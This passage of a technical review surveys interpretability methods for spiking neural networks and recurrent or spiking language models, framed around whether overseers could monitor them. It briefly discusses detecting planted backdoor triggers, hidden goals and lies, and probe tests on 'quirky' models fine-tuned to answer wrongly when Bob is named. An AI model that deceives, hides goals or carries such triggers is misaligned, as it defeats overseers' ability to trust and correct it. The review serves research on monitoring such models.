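SAM uses spike times but not the weights that determine each spike's effect. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) introduces Temporal Spike Attribution (TSA), which also uses the weights and the output neurons' potentials. TSA computes a decaying spike score like SAM's for every neuron, multiplies the scores by the outgoing weights layer by layer, and then multiplies the result by the probability the network gives each class. Unlike SAM, TSA separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

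One version also counts time steps without a spike. Each contributes $-\frac{1}{B}e^{-\gamma(t-t')}$, where $B$ is the size of a layer, so it weighs much less than a spike. The absence of spikes can still matter a great deal. In one example, an active toaster sensor together with inactive bathroom sensors indicated breakfast.

The experiments used two data sets. In the synthetic one, two on-off signals define four classes, one for each combination. The real data set contains recordings from on-off sensors in two people's homes over 35 days, labeled with activities such as sleeping. The networks had one to three layers, with at most 100 neurons in a hidden layer. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 93 to 98% on the synthetic data but 50 to 52% on the home data, where always guessing the most common class would score 9%.

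To test correctness, they inverted the input segments with the highest scores first and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. A good explanation makes accuracy collapse quickly, so lower is better:

| Data and network | TSA with silence | TSA, spikes only | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one layer | 0.115 | 0.404 | 0.628 |
| Synthetic, three layers | 0.520 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| Home sensors, one layer | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.329 |
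| Home sensors, three layers | 0.154 | 0.505 | 0.377 |

Counting silence helps in every case, but adding the weights alone makes no consistent difference in the three-layer networks. The curves for the two data sets can't be compared, because each starts at the network's accuracy, which is much lower for the home data.

Another test shuffled all inputs with a score of exactly zero and checked whether predictions stayed the same. TSA with silence scored 0.957 to 1.000, and SAM scored 0.553 to 0.737. The test probably favors TSA with silence, because a method that scores silent inputs leaves few exact zeros to shuffle.

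The method also works less well in deeper networks. It multiplies many weights smaller than one, so its scores shrink toward zero and their signs tend to alternate. The shrinking scores make deeper networks look better on two other measures, explanation size and stability under small input changes, because maps that are almost zero everywhere are small and can hardly differ. Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues themselves consider TSA too immature for practical use.

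### Saliency and integrated gradients

Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023) returned to surrogate gradients in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* and tested them more rigorously. Their saliency method uses the winning output neuron's spike count as the class score and computes that score's surrogate gradient at every pixel and time step. The gradient estimates how the score would change if a spike appeared or disappeared there.

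Bitar and colleagues also adapted integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one and so depends less on the slope at a single point. For an ordinary image, the path brightens gradually from black, and each intermediate image gets its own spike encoding. Recordings from an event camera, which emits spikes when pixels change, can't be scaled gradually because a spike is either present or absent. For these, they started with an empty recording and added more and more of the real recording's time steps.

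The networks had three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. One reached 63% accuracy on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, and another reached 81.4% on DVS128 Gesture, which contains event-camera recordings of hand gestures. For the image tests, Bitar and colleagues deleted or inserted the highest-scoring spikes in 600 correctly classified examples. With integrated gradients, inserting about 5% of the spikes brought accuracy to around 50%. On the gestures, deleting fewer than 5% of possible spike positions removed all evidence for the original class.

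On the images, deleting the spikes that SAM ranked highest did less damage than deleting spikes at random, whichever layer the map came from. Deleting the spikes it ranked lowest did more damage than random deletion. On the gesture recordings, however, the original ranking worked better than the reversed one. A user therefore couldn't know in advance whether a bright spot on the map marked an important region or an unimportant one. The earlier comparison with Grad-CAM had not revealed this problem.

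The heatmaps also depend on the input encoding, and they differed greatly across the four encodings that Bitar and colleagues tried. They showed clear clusters when each pixel fired once, at a time set by its brightness, but were mostly noise when pixels fired randomly at a rate set by brightness. The group also simulated lost and mistimed spikes inside the network, but reported the effect on accuracy and not on the heatmaps.

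### Explanations without spikes

*A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* (2025) describes two attribution methods that need only inputs and outputs. LIME alters segments of an image many times, records the outputs, and fits a simple model whose weights serve as scores. RISE hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes. Both would work on any chip that accepts inputs and returns outputs, even if nobody can read its internal state.

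LIME and RISE are slow because they run the network many times for each heatmap. On a desktop computer with a GPU, Bitar and colleagues measured 0.026 seconds per CIFAR-10 heatmap for saliency, 1.54 for integrated gradients, 8.39 for SAM, 13.27 for RISE and 49.78 for LIME. LIME and RISE did well in the tests that altered pixels, and the gradient methods did not outperform them. A fast, low-power chip might make the extra runs practical, but run-to-run noise would increase the number needed.

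Another approach is to explain a non-spiking copy of the network, called a surrogate model. This differs from a surrogate gradient, which replaces only a derivative. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes a 2025 paper with Kuo and Allen, Jung (2026) converts a trained spiking network into an ordinary one with the same learned weights, then applies SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect when added to different combinations of other features. The copy detected malicious network traffic with up to 87% accuracy, and its explanations agreed with those for a separately trained ordinary network. A second study applied the method to models of individual patients' depression and identified anxiety and diet as the main factors.

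Neither high accuracy nor agreement with another ordinary network proves that the copy works like the original. The copy and the original would need to give the same answers to the same inputs, especially unusual ones. Jung reports consistent overlap between the two, but a copy that receives only spike counts could not reproduce a decision that depends on whether neuron A fired before neuron B.

In a literature review, Jung found 44 relevant studies published up to 2024 and classed only 14 as explaining spiking networks themselves. In two of those 14, by Jung's account, the researchers did not apply the explanation method directly to the spiking network. Jung also criticizes a study that flattened spike trains into static tables, which discards their timing, before applying LIME and SHAP.

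Newer work has mostly extended existing methods. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), for example, applies gradient saliency to a spiking fraud detector. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) instead avoid the smoothed stand-in. A spike either happens or doesn't, which breaks gradients but lets them write a small network as a set of true-or-false statements. A logic solver then finds a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the classification, whatever values the other pixels take. This explanation can't include a completely irrelevant pixel, a guarantee that SHAP doesn't offer.

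So far this approach works only on very restricted networks. Kar and colleagues used neurons without leak, a single hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons, and weights limited either to 0 and 1 or to −1, 0 and 1. The networks recognized handwritten digits with 85 to 92% accuracy on all ten digits and 92 to 95% on only three. Kar and colleagues avoided timing codes because these need more time steps, which make the search much harder.

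### Heatmaps, hidden goals and lies

A heatmap can show that a decision is based on the wrong evidence. When one of the home-sensor networks mistook breakfast for lunch, TSA showed that the kitchen cupboard sensor counted toward both meals, but more strongly toward lunch. A heatmap might also expose a secret trigger planted in a model, provided the investigator already had an input containing the trigger.

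This still requires a reliable map, which is hard to get even for networks without spikes. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) tested attribution on ordinary models that read brain recordings, by checking whether removing the highest-scoring segments lowered the model's confidence most. For one model, SHAP ranked the segments perfectly and LIME ranked them roughly backward, though there were only five segments. The methods also disagreed on a classifier with both convolutional and spiking layers. *More than just a heatmap* compared that classifier's heatmaps for one brain scan with an expert's outline of the tumor. SHAP scored 0.342, LIME 0.441 and Grad-CAM 0.639. A high score means that the map looks sensible to a doctor, but the classifier may have relied on something outside the tumor. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that a poor map may be the fault of the model or of the explanation method.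 Unreliable heatmaps on a spiking network are therefore weak evidence that spikes are the problem.

Attribution may not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose a language model recognizes a false figure in a financial report but says the report is accurate. Attribution might highlight that figure, but it might also do so if the model had misjudged the figure. The two cases differ in what the model represents internally, which a map of the input doesn't show. Searching for meaningful units inside a spiking network, as *SVEBI* does, comes closer to showing this. A hidden goal is even harder to detect, because attribution starts from an output, and a goal that has not yet influenced any output leaves nothing to attribute. These experiments include no deception on which to test a method, since the image and sensor classifiers choose among at most 200 labels and deception has no evident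 use in their tasks.

Of these experiments, the ones on detecting unfamiliar inputs are closest to monitoring. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that counts spikes in hidden layers and flags an input whose pattern is far from those typical of the training data. A heatmap then shows which parts of the image caused the detector to flag it. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains each layer to respond strongly to familiar inputs and hardly at all to others. It outperforms earlier detectors for spiking networks. Both detectors read internal spikes, so they are modest evidence that activation monitors can work on small spiking networks.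 But they are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, so they could miss a model that lies in answer to an ordinary question.

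## Experiments that look for meaningful units inside spiking networks

Attribution ranks the parts of an input, but an overseer looking for a hidden goal needs to know what the parts of the network represent. Researchers have searched trained spiking networks for single filters that matter to a class and for groups of neurons that fire together. They have also rewritten very small networks as logical rules. All these experiments used image classifiers simulated on ordinary computers.

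### Filters that matter to a class

A filter in an image network is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. In an ordinary network, each image gives one map of numbers per filter. A spiking network gives a map of zeros and ones at every time step. In *SVEBI*, De Laet and colleagues average the $T$ maps of filter $f$ into one:

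$$\bar{S}^f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S^f_t$$

This reduces the spikes to a count code, so the next steps can come from an existing method for ordinary networks. De Laet and colleagues record the responses of $m$ filters to $N$ training images in a matrix $X$, and the class that the network predicts for each image in a matrix $L$. Then they fit a matrix of weights $W$:

$$\min_W \lVert X^\top W - L^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_c \rVert_1 \le \mu \ \text{ for every class } c$$

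Each column $w_c$ is in effect a linear probe that predicts class $c$ from all the filters at once. The limit $\mu$ on the sum of the column's absolute weights pushes most of the weights to zero, and the filters that keep a nonzero weight count as relevant to the class. Because $L$ holds the network's predictions instead of the correct labels, these filters correlate with the network's decisions, including its mistakes.

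De Laet and colleagues tried this on two networks. A small one recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 98.79% accuracy in 10 time steps. The other, a spiking version of the 19-layer image network VGG19, distinguished 50 kinds of animals with 89.83% accuracy in 25 time steps.

A filter can predict a decision without contributing to it. To test for this, the researchers set the output of a class's relevant filters to zero and measured accuracy on that class, then did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen filters. Removing the relevant filters lowered accuracy substantially more in both networks, for all 50 values of $\mu$ they tried. This shows that the regression found filters that contribute to the network's decisions, and it is one of the few experiments in this literature that intervene on the inside of a spiking network.

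The experiment doesn't show that the filters are specific to their class, because De Laet and colleagues measured accuracy only on the class whose filters they had removed. A "tiger" filter might matter just as much for leopards or trucks. In the larger network, 318 of the 392 relevant filters were in the last convolutional layer. They don't report drawing the random filters from the same layers, so part of the difference may come from that layer being important in general.

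To see what a filter had learned, the researchers averaged the 100 image patches that made it respond most. Some averages showed the fur of tigers, zebras and leopards, and one, for the ox, showed a horned head. Others, for the polar bear and the dolphin, showed the animal's usual surroundings, a shortcut an overseer would want to find. But pictures like these can mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a 2021 finding that the top examples for random directions in a network look coherent about as often as those for trained neurons.

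Heatmaps built from the relevant filters gave mixed results. On the animal images they scored 0.76 for insertion, against 0.36 for integrated gradients, but integrated gradients did better at deletion.

Averaging gives every time step equal weight, which De Laet and colleagues list as a limitation. With 25 time steps, a filter position that spikes at steps 1 to 5 and one that spikes at steps 21 to 25 both average 0.2. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal any harm from equal weighting. The networks received the same still image at every step, so the input had no timing to encode, and the animal network started from the weights of a non-spiking VGG19. Sound or event-camera recordings would be a harder test.

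### Groups of neurons that fire together

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) keeps the individual time steps and examines which neurons in neighboring layers fire at the same moment. The network is a spiking ResNet-18 (an image network with shortcuts around its layers) with 11.2 million parameters. It reaches 72.18% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network processes each of the 10,000 test images for four time steps, so every neuron produces a sequence of 40,000 zeros and ones. The researchers recorded about 8,000 neurons per layer.

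They measured the correlation between neurons $A$ and $B$ with the spike time tiling coefficient:

$$\mathrm{STTC} = \frac{q_{AB} + q_{BA}}{2}, \qquad q_{AB} = \frac{P_A - T_B}{1 - P_A T_B}$$

In general, the coefficient counts spikes that fall within a small window of each other. Here the window is a single time step, so $P_A$ is the share of $A$'s spikes that coincide with a spike from $B$, and $T_B$ is the share of time steps in which $B$ fires. Subtracting $T_B$ removes the coincidences expected by chance. The term $q_{BA}$ is the same with $A$ and $B$ swapped.

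Neurons in this network fire 0.072 times per image on average. Two neurons at that rate each spike 720 times, or in 1.8% of time steps. About 13 of their spikes would coincide by chance, giving a coefficient near 0. If 72 coincided, $P_A$ and $P_B$ would be 0.1 and the coefficient would be 0.082. If all 720 coincided, the coefficient would be 1. The correction matters for neurons that spike this rarely because many simpler measures depend heavily on firing rate.

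To test which correlations were significant, the researchers shifted the spike trains by random amounts 150 times and recomputed the coefficient each time. A pair passed if its original coefficient was more than four standard deviations above the average of the shifted ones. About 7.8% of pairs passed between layers 1 and 2, 7% between layers 8 and 9, and 13.9% between layers 15 and 16. If the correlations were normally distributed noise, about 0.003% would pass.

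The neurons in a significant pair don't have to be connected. Two neurons that both respond to stripes will fire together whenever a zebra appears, even if no weight links them. Connected pairs contribute more in the early and middle layers, but unconnected pairs contribute about as much in the last two layers.

For each neuron, the researchers then grouped all the neurons in the previous layer that were significantly correlated with it and counted how many fired at once. The neuron mostly stayed silent until an unusually large part of its group was active, and then its firing probability rose steeply, like a ReLU with a threshold. The steep part covered roughly the top 8% of co-firing events, when around 5 to 16% of the group fired together. During these events, the image shown was also more likely to belong to the neuron's preferred class or a similar one.

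Knowing which neurons in the group had fired barely improved predictions over knowing how many had fired. If this held for larger models, an observer could summarize a group by one number, which would make monitoring easier. However, the count predicts only whether the next neuron fires, and two different sets of firing neurons could still represent different things even if they were the same size.

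A ReLU also fits many neurons poorly. An analysis of how stable the curves were excluded these neurons, removing 2,424 from the first pair of layers, 5,946 from the middle pair (well over half of those sampled there), and 11 from the last pair.

A control experiment shuffled the trained weights within each layer. In the early and middle layers, the share of significant pairs hardly changed, so it can't be a sign of learning. But the characteristic response curves disappeared, and deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups. This suggests that training creates the curves, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because shuffling left most neurons inactive. Fewer than 40% remained active in one pair of layers and fewer than 10% in the other.

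When the researchers replaced 90% of each image's signal with random noise, firing rates fell and the groups feeding the last layer rarely fired together. When they did, the image was mostly unrelated to the neuron's preferred class. The researchers also tried an adversarial attack, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. Neurons that carried a lot of information about the class kept nearly the same response curves, while less informative ones varied more. Unusual co-firing might therefore be a sign of a manipulated input. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect attacked images this way, but describe measuring its accuracy under varied conditions as ongoing work.

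All of this evidence is correlational. A group and its neuron may fire together because the group drives the neuron, or because both respond to the same images. Silencing the group during a large co-firing event would help distinguish between these explanations, since the neuron should then stop firing only if it depends on the group. *Rare Events, Real Signals* identifies such causal tests as the next step.

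### A spiking network as a set of logical rules

One can work out causes exactly in a small enough network. Kar and colleagues create a true-or-false variable for every neuron at every time step and write an equation that specifies when it is true. Their leak-free neurons reset to zero after each spike.

Suppose input neurons A and B both connect to neuron X with weight 1, and X has a threshold of 2. Let $a_1$ mean "A spikes at step 1", and so on. At step 1, X fires only if both inputs spike. At step 2, it also fires if it kept one unit of potential from step 1 and now receives at least one spike:

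$$x_1 \leftrightarrow a_1 \wedge b_1$$

$$x_2 \leftrightarrow (a_2 \wedge b_2) \vee \big((a_1 \oplus b_1) \wedge (a_2 \vee b_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two". If both inputs spike at step 1, X fires immediately and carries nothing over to step 2.

Now let A spike only at step 1 and B only at step 2, so that X fires at step 2. To find a minimal set of facts that guarantees this, which they call an *abductive explanation*, Kar and colleagues start with every fact about the input and try to drop them one by one:

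- A was silent at step 2. X fires whether or not this is true, so the fact can go.
- B was silent at step 1. Without this fact, B might have spiked then, X would have fired and reset at step 1, and B's later spike alone would not have made it fire again. The fact stays.
- A spiked at step 1, and B spiked at step 2. Without either fact, X might have received only one spike in total, so both stay.

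The explanation is that A spiked at step 1, and B spiked at step 2 but not at step 1. It includes both timing and silence, which a spike count of one for each input would leave out.

In their experiments, Kar and colleagues explained the output at a given step using only the pixels at that step, so earlier spikes matter only through the potential they left behind. In the example, X has a stored potential of 1, and the whole explanation is "B spiked at step 2".

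Checking each guarantee requires a solver. A SAT solver determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. Here it searches for a case in which the chosen facts hold but the output differs, and if there is none, the guarantee holds. An SMT solver does the same but can also handle sums and inequalities, which can make the formula much shorter. A purely logical formula has to list every set of inputs that is just large enough to make a neuron fire. For a neuron with 20 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 10, that means listing 184,756 sets of 10 inputs, whereas an SMT solver needs only one inequality stating that the sum is at least 10.

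| Weights | Hidden neurons | Solver | Mean search time | Pixels in explanation (of 784) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 8 to 32 | SAT | 5.8 to 11.1 hours | 98 to 214 |
| 0, 1 | 8 to 32 | SMT | 192 to 491 seconds | 98 to 214 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 32 to 128 | SMT | 0.27 to 1.0 hours | 280 to 437 |

The networks in the first two rows distinguished only the digits 1, 5 and 9, while those in the last row distinguished all ten digits. An explanation that lists 437 pixels is correct but barely readable. It may also not be the only minimal explanation, because dropping facts in a different order can leave a different set.

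Kar and colleagues also measured how often SHAP marks irrelevant pixels as relevant. Many pixels in these networks have no connection to the hidden layer, so they can't influence the output. Of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant, 57% were unconnected when it used 10,000 samples and 37% when it used a million. An exact SHAP score for an input with no influence is normally zero, so much of this error probably comes from estimating the scores with too few samples. Still, a million samples is a lot for a 784-pixel image.

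They argue that their method scales well with input size because the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. But each check is itself a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially in the worst case. In their tests, running time didn't rise steadily with network size (the network with 128 hidden neurons was the fastest in its group), but all the networks were tiny by modern standards. A language model would be millions of times larger, and its weights would take more than three values.

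The approach shows that discrete spikes can help with interpretation because they allow exact statements about a network. In principle, it could also explain a decision in terms of hidden neurons instead of pixels. *Causal pieces* (2025) applies a related idea to networks that compute with spike times. It divides the input space into regions where the same subnetwork causes the output.

### Does sparse spiking make a network easier to understand?

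Some researchers expect spiking networks to be more interpretable because few neurons fire at once and each spike is a distinct event. *A spinal-inspired spiking neural network for continuous finger-joint kinematics estimation* (2026), which estimates finger movements from muscle signals, calls its network's firing rates and spike intervals "meaningful by construction". The evidence is that they differ between movements. However, any network that can tell those movements apart must have some internal values that differ between them, so this alone doesn't show that spiking networks are more interpretable.

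The broader argument depends on treating two kinds of sparsity as the same. Activity is sparse when few neurons fire, and features are sparse when few concepts are present in any one input. Barez and colleagues point out, in discussing sparse autoencoders, that having few active features does not mean the hidden state is sparse. A layer can also have sparse activity even if its neurons do not each have a single meaning.

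A layer of 1,000 neurons might represent 10,000 features, with each feature making four neurons spike and each input containing five features. At most 20 neurons, or 2% of the layer, would spike at a time, but the average neuron would respond to 40 features. Someone who saw it spike would have to look at other neurons to know which of the 40 was present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this situation, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features, as typical of neural networks. A sparse autoencoder could be as useful for such a spiking layer as for a transformer.

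*A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing* (2026) reports something similar in a trained spiking network. On average, 33 of its 1,024 output neurons were active for a picture of a flower, down from 353. The 32 most active neurons overlapped by 55% between flower species, down from 98%, so the neurons had become more selective. Random sets of that size would still share only about 3%. Because flowers have features in common, a shared neuron isn't necessarily responding to unrelated things. A linear classifier could not reliably identify the flowers in a 17-class dataset from these sparse spikes, so sparse activity doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work.

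In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) compared spiking networks that have similar accuracy but different internal organization. They trained some image classifiers in the standard way, others with a new "push-pull" loss that penalizes activity outside the set of neurons assigned to the correct class, and others with the connections between those sets removed. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, all versions reached 91 to 92% accuracy.

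| Network | Spikes per neuron per step | Separate pathways for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained with spikes | 0.174 | none visible |
| Standard, converted | 0.377 | none visible |
| Push-pull loss, fully connected | 0.035 | partial |
| Push-pull loss, connections removed | 0.045 | yes, by design |

Standard training produced neither very sparse activity nor visible pathways. The fully connected push-pull network fired slightly less than the one with separate pathways, but its activity was less cleanly separated, so firing rate was a poor guide to how well organized a network was. (Bazhenov and colleagues call the fully connected network's activity globally entangled in one place and its crosstalk minimal in another.) They judged the standard networks by looking at pictures of their weights. This is weak evidence because hidden neurons have no natural order, so related neurons could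 be scattered across the picture.

Separate pathways show an auditor which class won, but not which image properties made it win. They also require a list of classes before training, and nobody has such a list for the concepts in a language model.

The best evidence that sparsity makes neurons easier to interpret comes from a network without spikes. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on children's stories and allowed only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons in each MLP to pass on a signal. A language model described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new texts. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions averaged 0.866 for the sparse model's neurons, compared with 0.667 for an equally wide model without the limit and 0.605 for a narrower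 one that predicted text equally well. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce an individual prediction of the sparse model.

So sparsity can make neurons much easier to interpret if the limit on active neurons is strict and the layer is wide enough for concepts to have their own neurons. In the sparse transformer, 0.1% of MLP neurons were active at a time, compared with an average of 1.8% per time step in the spiking ResNet and about 4% to 43% in Bazhenov and colleagues' networks. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed one of the sparse layers into an ordinary dense one, each dense neuron combined roughly 150 sparse ones.

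Milder pressure toward sparsity has a less clear effect. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an activation function designed to make transformer neurons more interpretable did so for some neurons but made others harder to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) finds that neurons with one clear meaning often occur in the same layer as neurons with several unrelated ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that neurons with several meanings arise even in models with more capacity than they need. An overseer would have to test a spiking network's neurons individually before relying on them.

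### Sparse autoencoders, patching and steering

No published study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on a spiking network, patched activations between two of the network's runs, or controlled its behavior with a steering vector, even in simulation. De Laet and colleagues come closest to patching, but they replaced filter outputs with zeros instead of values from another run. Their method shows that a filter matters, but patching could show what information it carries.

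A suitable language model for these experiments already exists. In *NeuronSpark*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a spiking language model with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch, by their account the first of that size. It processes each token in 12 internal steps, and its neurons adjust their leak and threshold to the token. Tang and colleagues found that the first pieces of content words rely on later steps than words like "the" do (5.8 versus 3.8 on average). Neurons in deeper layers also keep their potential for longer, about 7.8 steps compared with 3.5 in early layers. These averages describe how the model distributes computation over time, but they don't identify what any neuron or direction represents.

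*NeuronSpark* keeps a continuous residual stream, and its modules pass on the potential that remains after a spike instead of the spike. Researchers could therefore probe the stream, train a sparse autoencoder on it or add a steering vector to it, much as they would with a transformer. For the same reason, success would be weak evidence that these methods work on networks whose layers exchange only spikes.

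## Tests on language models that are not ordinary transformers

Researchers have tried several of the standard tools on recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which resemble spiking networks in how they carry information forward. An RNN compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size and updates that state with each new token, much as a spiking neuron updates its membrane potential. A transformer instead stores vectors from earlier tokens and uses them when processing later ones.

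### Recurrent language models

The closest completed test of transfer is Paulo, Marshall and Belrose's *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They applied methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, two RNN designs that performed about as well as transformers of the same size. They fitted every tool anew on the RNNs, so their results show whether the methods work on RNNs, but not whether a probe trained on a transformer would work on an RNN without retraining.

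One experiment used "quirky" models, fine-tuned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly if it contained Bob. Paulo and colleagues trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether they could find the correct answer to hard Bob questions. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. They compared Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. These are averages over eleven tasks:

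| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Mamba's difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment but 0.49 on modular addition. The model itself scored only 0.59 on hard modular addition, even for Alice, so it may have had little knowledge for a probe to find. A detector that used the probes' outputs to flag unusual inputs did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

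Steering worked too, though weakly. The researchers computed steering vectors for seven behaviors, including refusal and survival instinct, and measured how much the vectors changed the probability of the answer that matched the behavior. The largest change was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the transformer. The probabilities for refusal and sycophancy hardly changed in either model. The larger RWKV model responded less than Llama 2, a transformer of similar size, but more consistently across layers.

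An RNN can also be steered through its recurrent state. For *state steering*, Paulo and colleagues computed the steering vector from this state instead of the residual stream. Adding the vector to the state changed behavior in both RNNs. Combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state. In another test, they computed a state vector from one pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English", and added it once, just before RWKV's response. The model then told a story about a dog in French. Ordinary steering has to change the activations at every token, so state steering could be useful on a chip that allows only occasional writes.

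The third method was the tuned lens, which trains one linear map per layer to predict the next token from intermediate activations. The predictions improved steadily with depth in both RNNs, as they do in transformers. Paulo and colleagues point out that the lens requires only a residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. That probably explains much of their success, and is a reason for caution about networks without one. They did not test methods that trace circuits of connected units.

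Later work extends these results to sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) finds near-complete alignment between the features of Mamba and those of Pythia, a transformer. But the Pythia dictionary had 32,768 features and the Mamba dictionary only 12,288, which gave each Mamba feature more possible matches. The researchers conclude that steering and circuit analysis should transfer as well, though matching features doesn't test either.

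*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) examines a much larger model from the Qwen 3.5 family, whose layers alternate between recurrence and attention. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model and used them to turn probes into steering vectors. They found that the model's behavior is set while it processes the prompt and is then carried forward in the recurrent state. If so, steering that begins when the model starts generating text may come too late, and an overseer may need access to the recurrent state.

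*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) uses steering to relieve structural bottlenecks in Mamba and extends the method to related models. The paper leaves open whether the approach would work on very large models.

### SpikingBrain

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, came closer to neuromorphic computing by converting an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-7B. They first replaced its attention mechanism. In their 7-billion-parameter model, half the layers attend only to the most recent 4,000 or so tokens, and the other half keep a running state. A second model has 76 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. They started both models from Qwen's weights and trained them on at least 150 billion more tokens.

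Next, the researchers turned activations into spike counts. With a fixed threshold, some neurons would stay silent and others would fire constantly, so they made the threshold $\theta$ depend on the activations $x$ themselves:

$$\theta(x) = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{mean}(|x|), \qquad s = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\theta(x)}\right)$$

A larger $k$ gives more spikes and finer rounding. Suppose $k = 2$ and the activations are 0.2, −0.5, 1.1 and 3.0. Their average size is 1.2, so the threshold is 0.6 and the counts are 0, −1, 2 and 5. Multiplying the counts by the threshold gives 0, −0.6, 1.2 and 3.0. Each error is at most half the threshold. The formula sets no maximum count, so it does not clip large activations as a fixed spike window does.

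A chip could send these counts in three ways:

- *Binary* code uses one spike per unit, so a count of 256 takes 256 time steps. It has no negative spikes, which rules it out for the signed counts above.
- *Ternary* code also allows spikes of −1. Centering the range of counts on zero halves the number of steps to 128.
- *Bitwise* code writes the count in base 2, which takes eight steps. A count of 5 becomes 1, 0, 1, with the steps worth 1, 2 and 4. In the signed version, −5 becomes −1, 0, −1.

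As in *LAS*, the number of spikes in the bitwise code doesn't indicate how large a value is (3 takes two spikes and 4 takes only one), so an observer needs a weighted sum of the spikes. With signed bitwise coding, neurons in the 7B model fired 1.13 spikes on average, and about 69% of the time slots were empty.

Spike coding and rounding the weights to 8 bits together lowered the 7B model's average score on seven tests from 70.0% to 68.8%. The earlier switch to the new attention had a much larger effect, with the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, falling from 74.2% for Qwen to 65.8%. The new attention and the extra training are therefore probably bigger obstacles to reusing Qwen's probes than the spikes are.

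Pan and colleagues ran both models on GPUs, which compute each count in one step without spreading it over time. They estimate that suitable event-driven hardware would use 97.7% less energy per multiplication than 16-bit arithmetic, but this figure assumes idealized hardware.

The model converts only the inputs to its large weight matrices into spike counts. The residual stream stays continuous, so researchers could attach a probe or a sparse autoencoder to it, or add a steering vector. They could also read the spike counts. On a GPU, the model meets the requirements for readable, comparable and writable state and for fixed weights. Its gradients are only approximate, because they are computed as if the rounding step changed nothing. On an event-driven chip, access to the state would depend on the chip.

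In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted the smaller Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model, using only 14 billion tokens before instruction tuning. Of its 36 layers, 26 combine a recurrent state with a short attention window, nine attend to selected blocks of earlier tokens, and the last keeps full attention.

The most important change for oversight is in the first stage of training. This stage used the original transformer as a teacher and penalized differences in every layer's attention output as well as in the final predictions. This pushes the new model's internal activations toward the original's, which should help old probes and steering vectors work on the new model. But the stage covered only 3 billion tokens, and later training could make the two models diverge again.

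SpikingBrain2.0 rounds activations to 8 bits in groups of 128, each with its own threshold, and sends each number as a signed bitwise code with seven steps. About 64% of the steps are empty, and the average score on eight tests fell from 63.9% to 63.5%. A separate version for GPUs uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. The hardware results come from a simulated circuit, which needed 70.6% less area and 46.5 to 48.1% less power, depending on clock speed, than a conventional 8-bit design. A probe, autoencoder or steering vector could attach in the same places as in the first SpikingBrain, and the GPU version meets the same requirements.

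### The MatMul-free model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, put a language model on real neuromorphic chips. The model has 370 million parameters and restricts its main weights to three values, $-a$, 0 and $a$, so additions and subtractions can replace matrix multiplication ("MatMul"). Instead of attention, each block keeps a state $h_t$:

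$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot c_t$$

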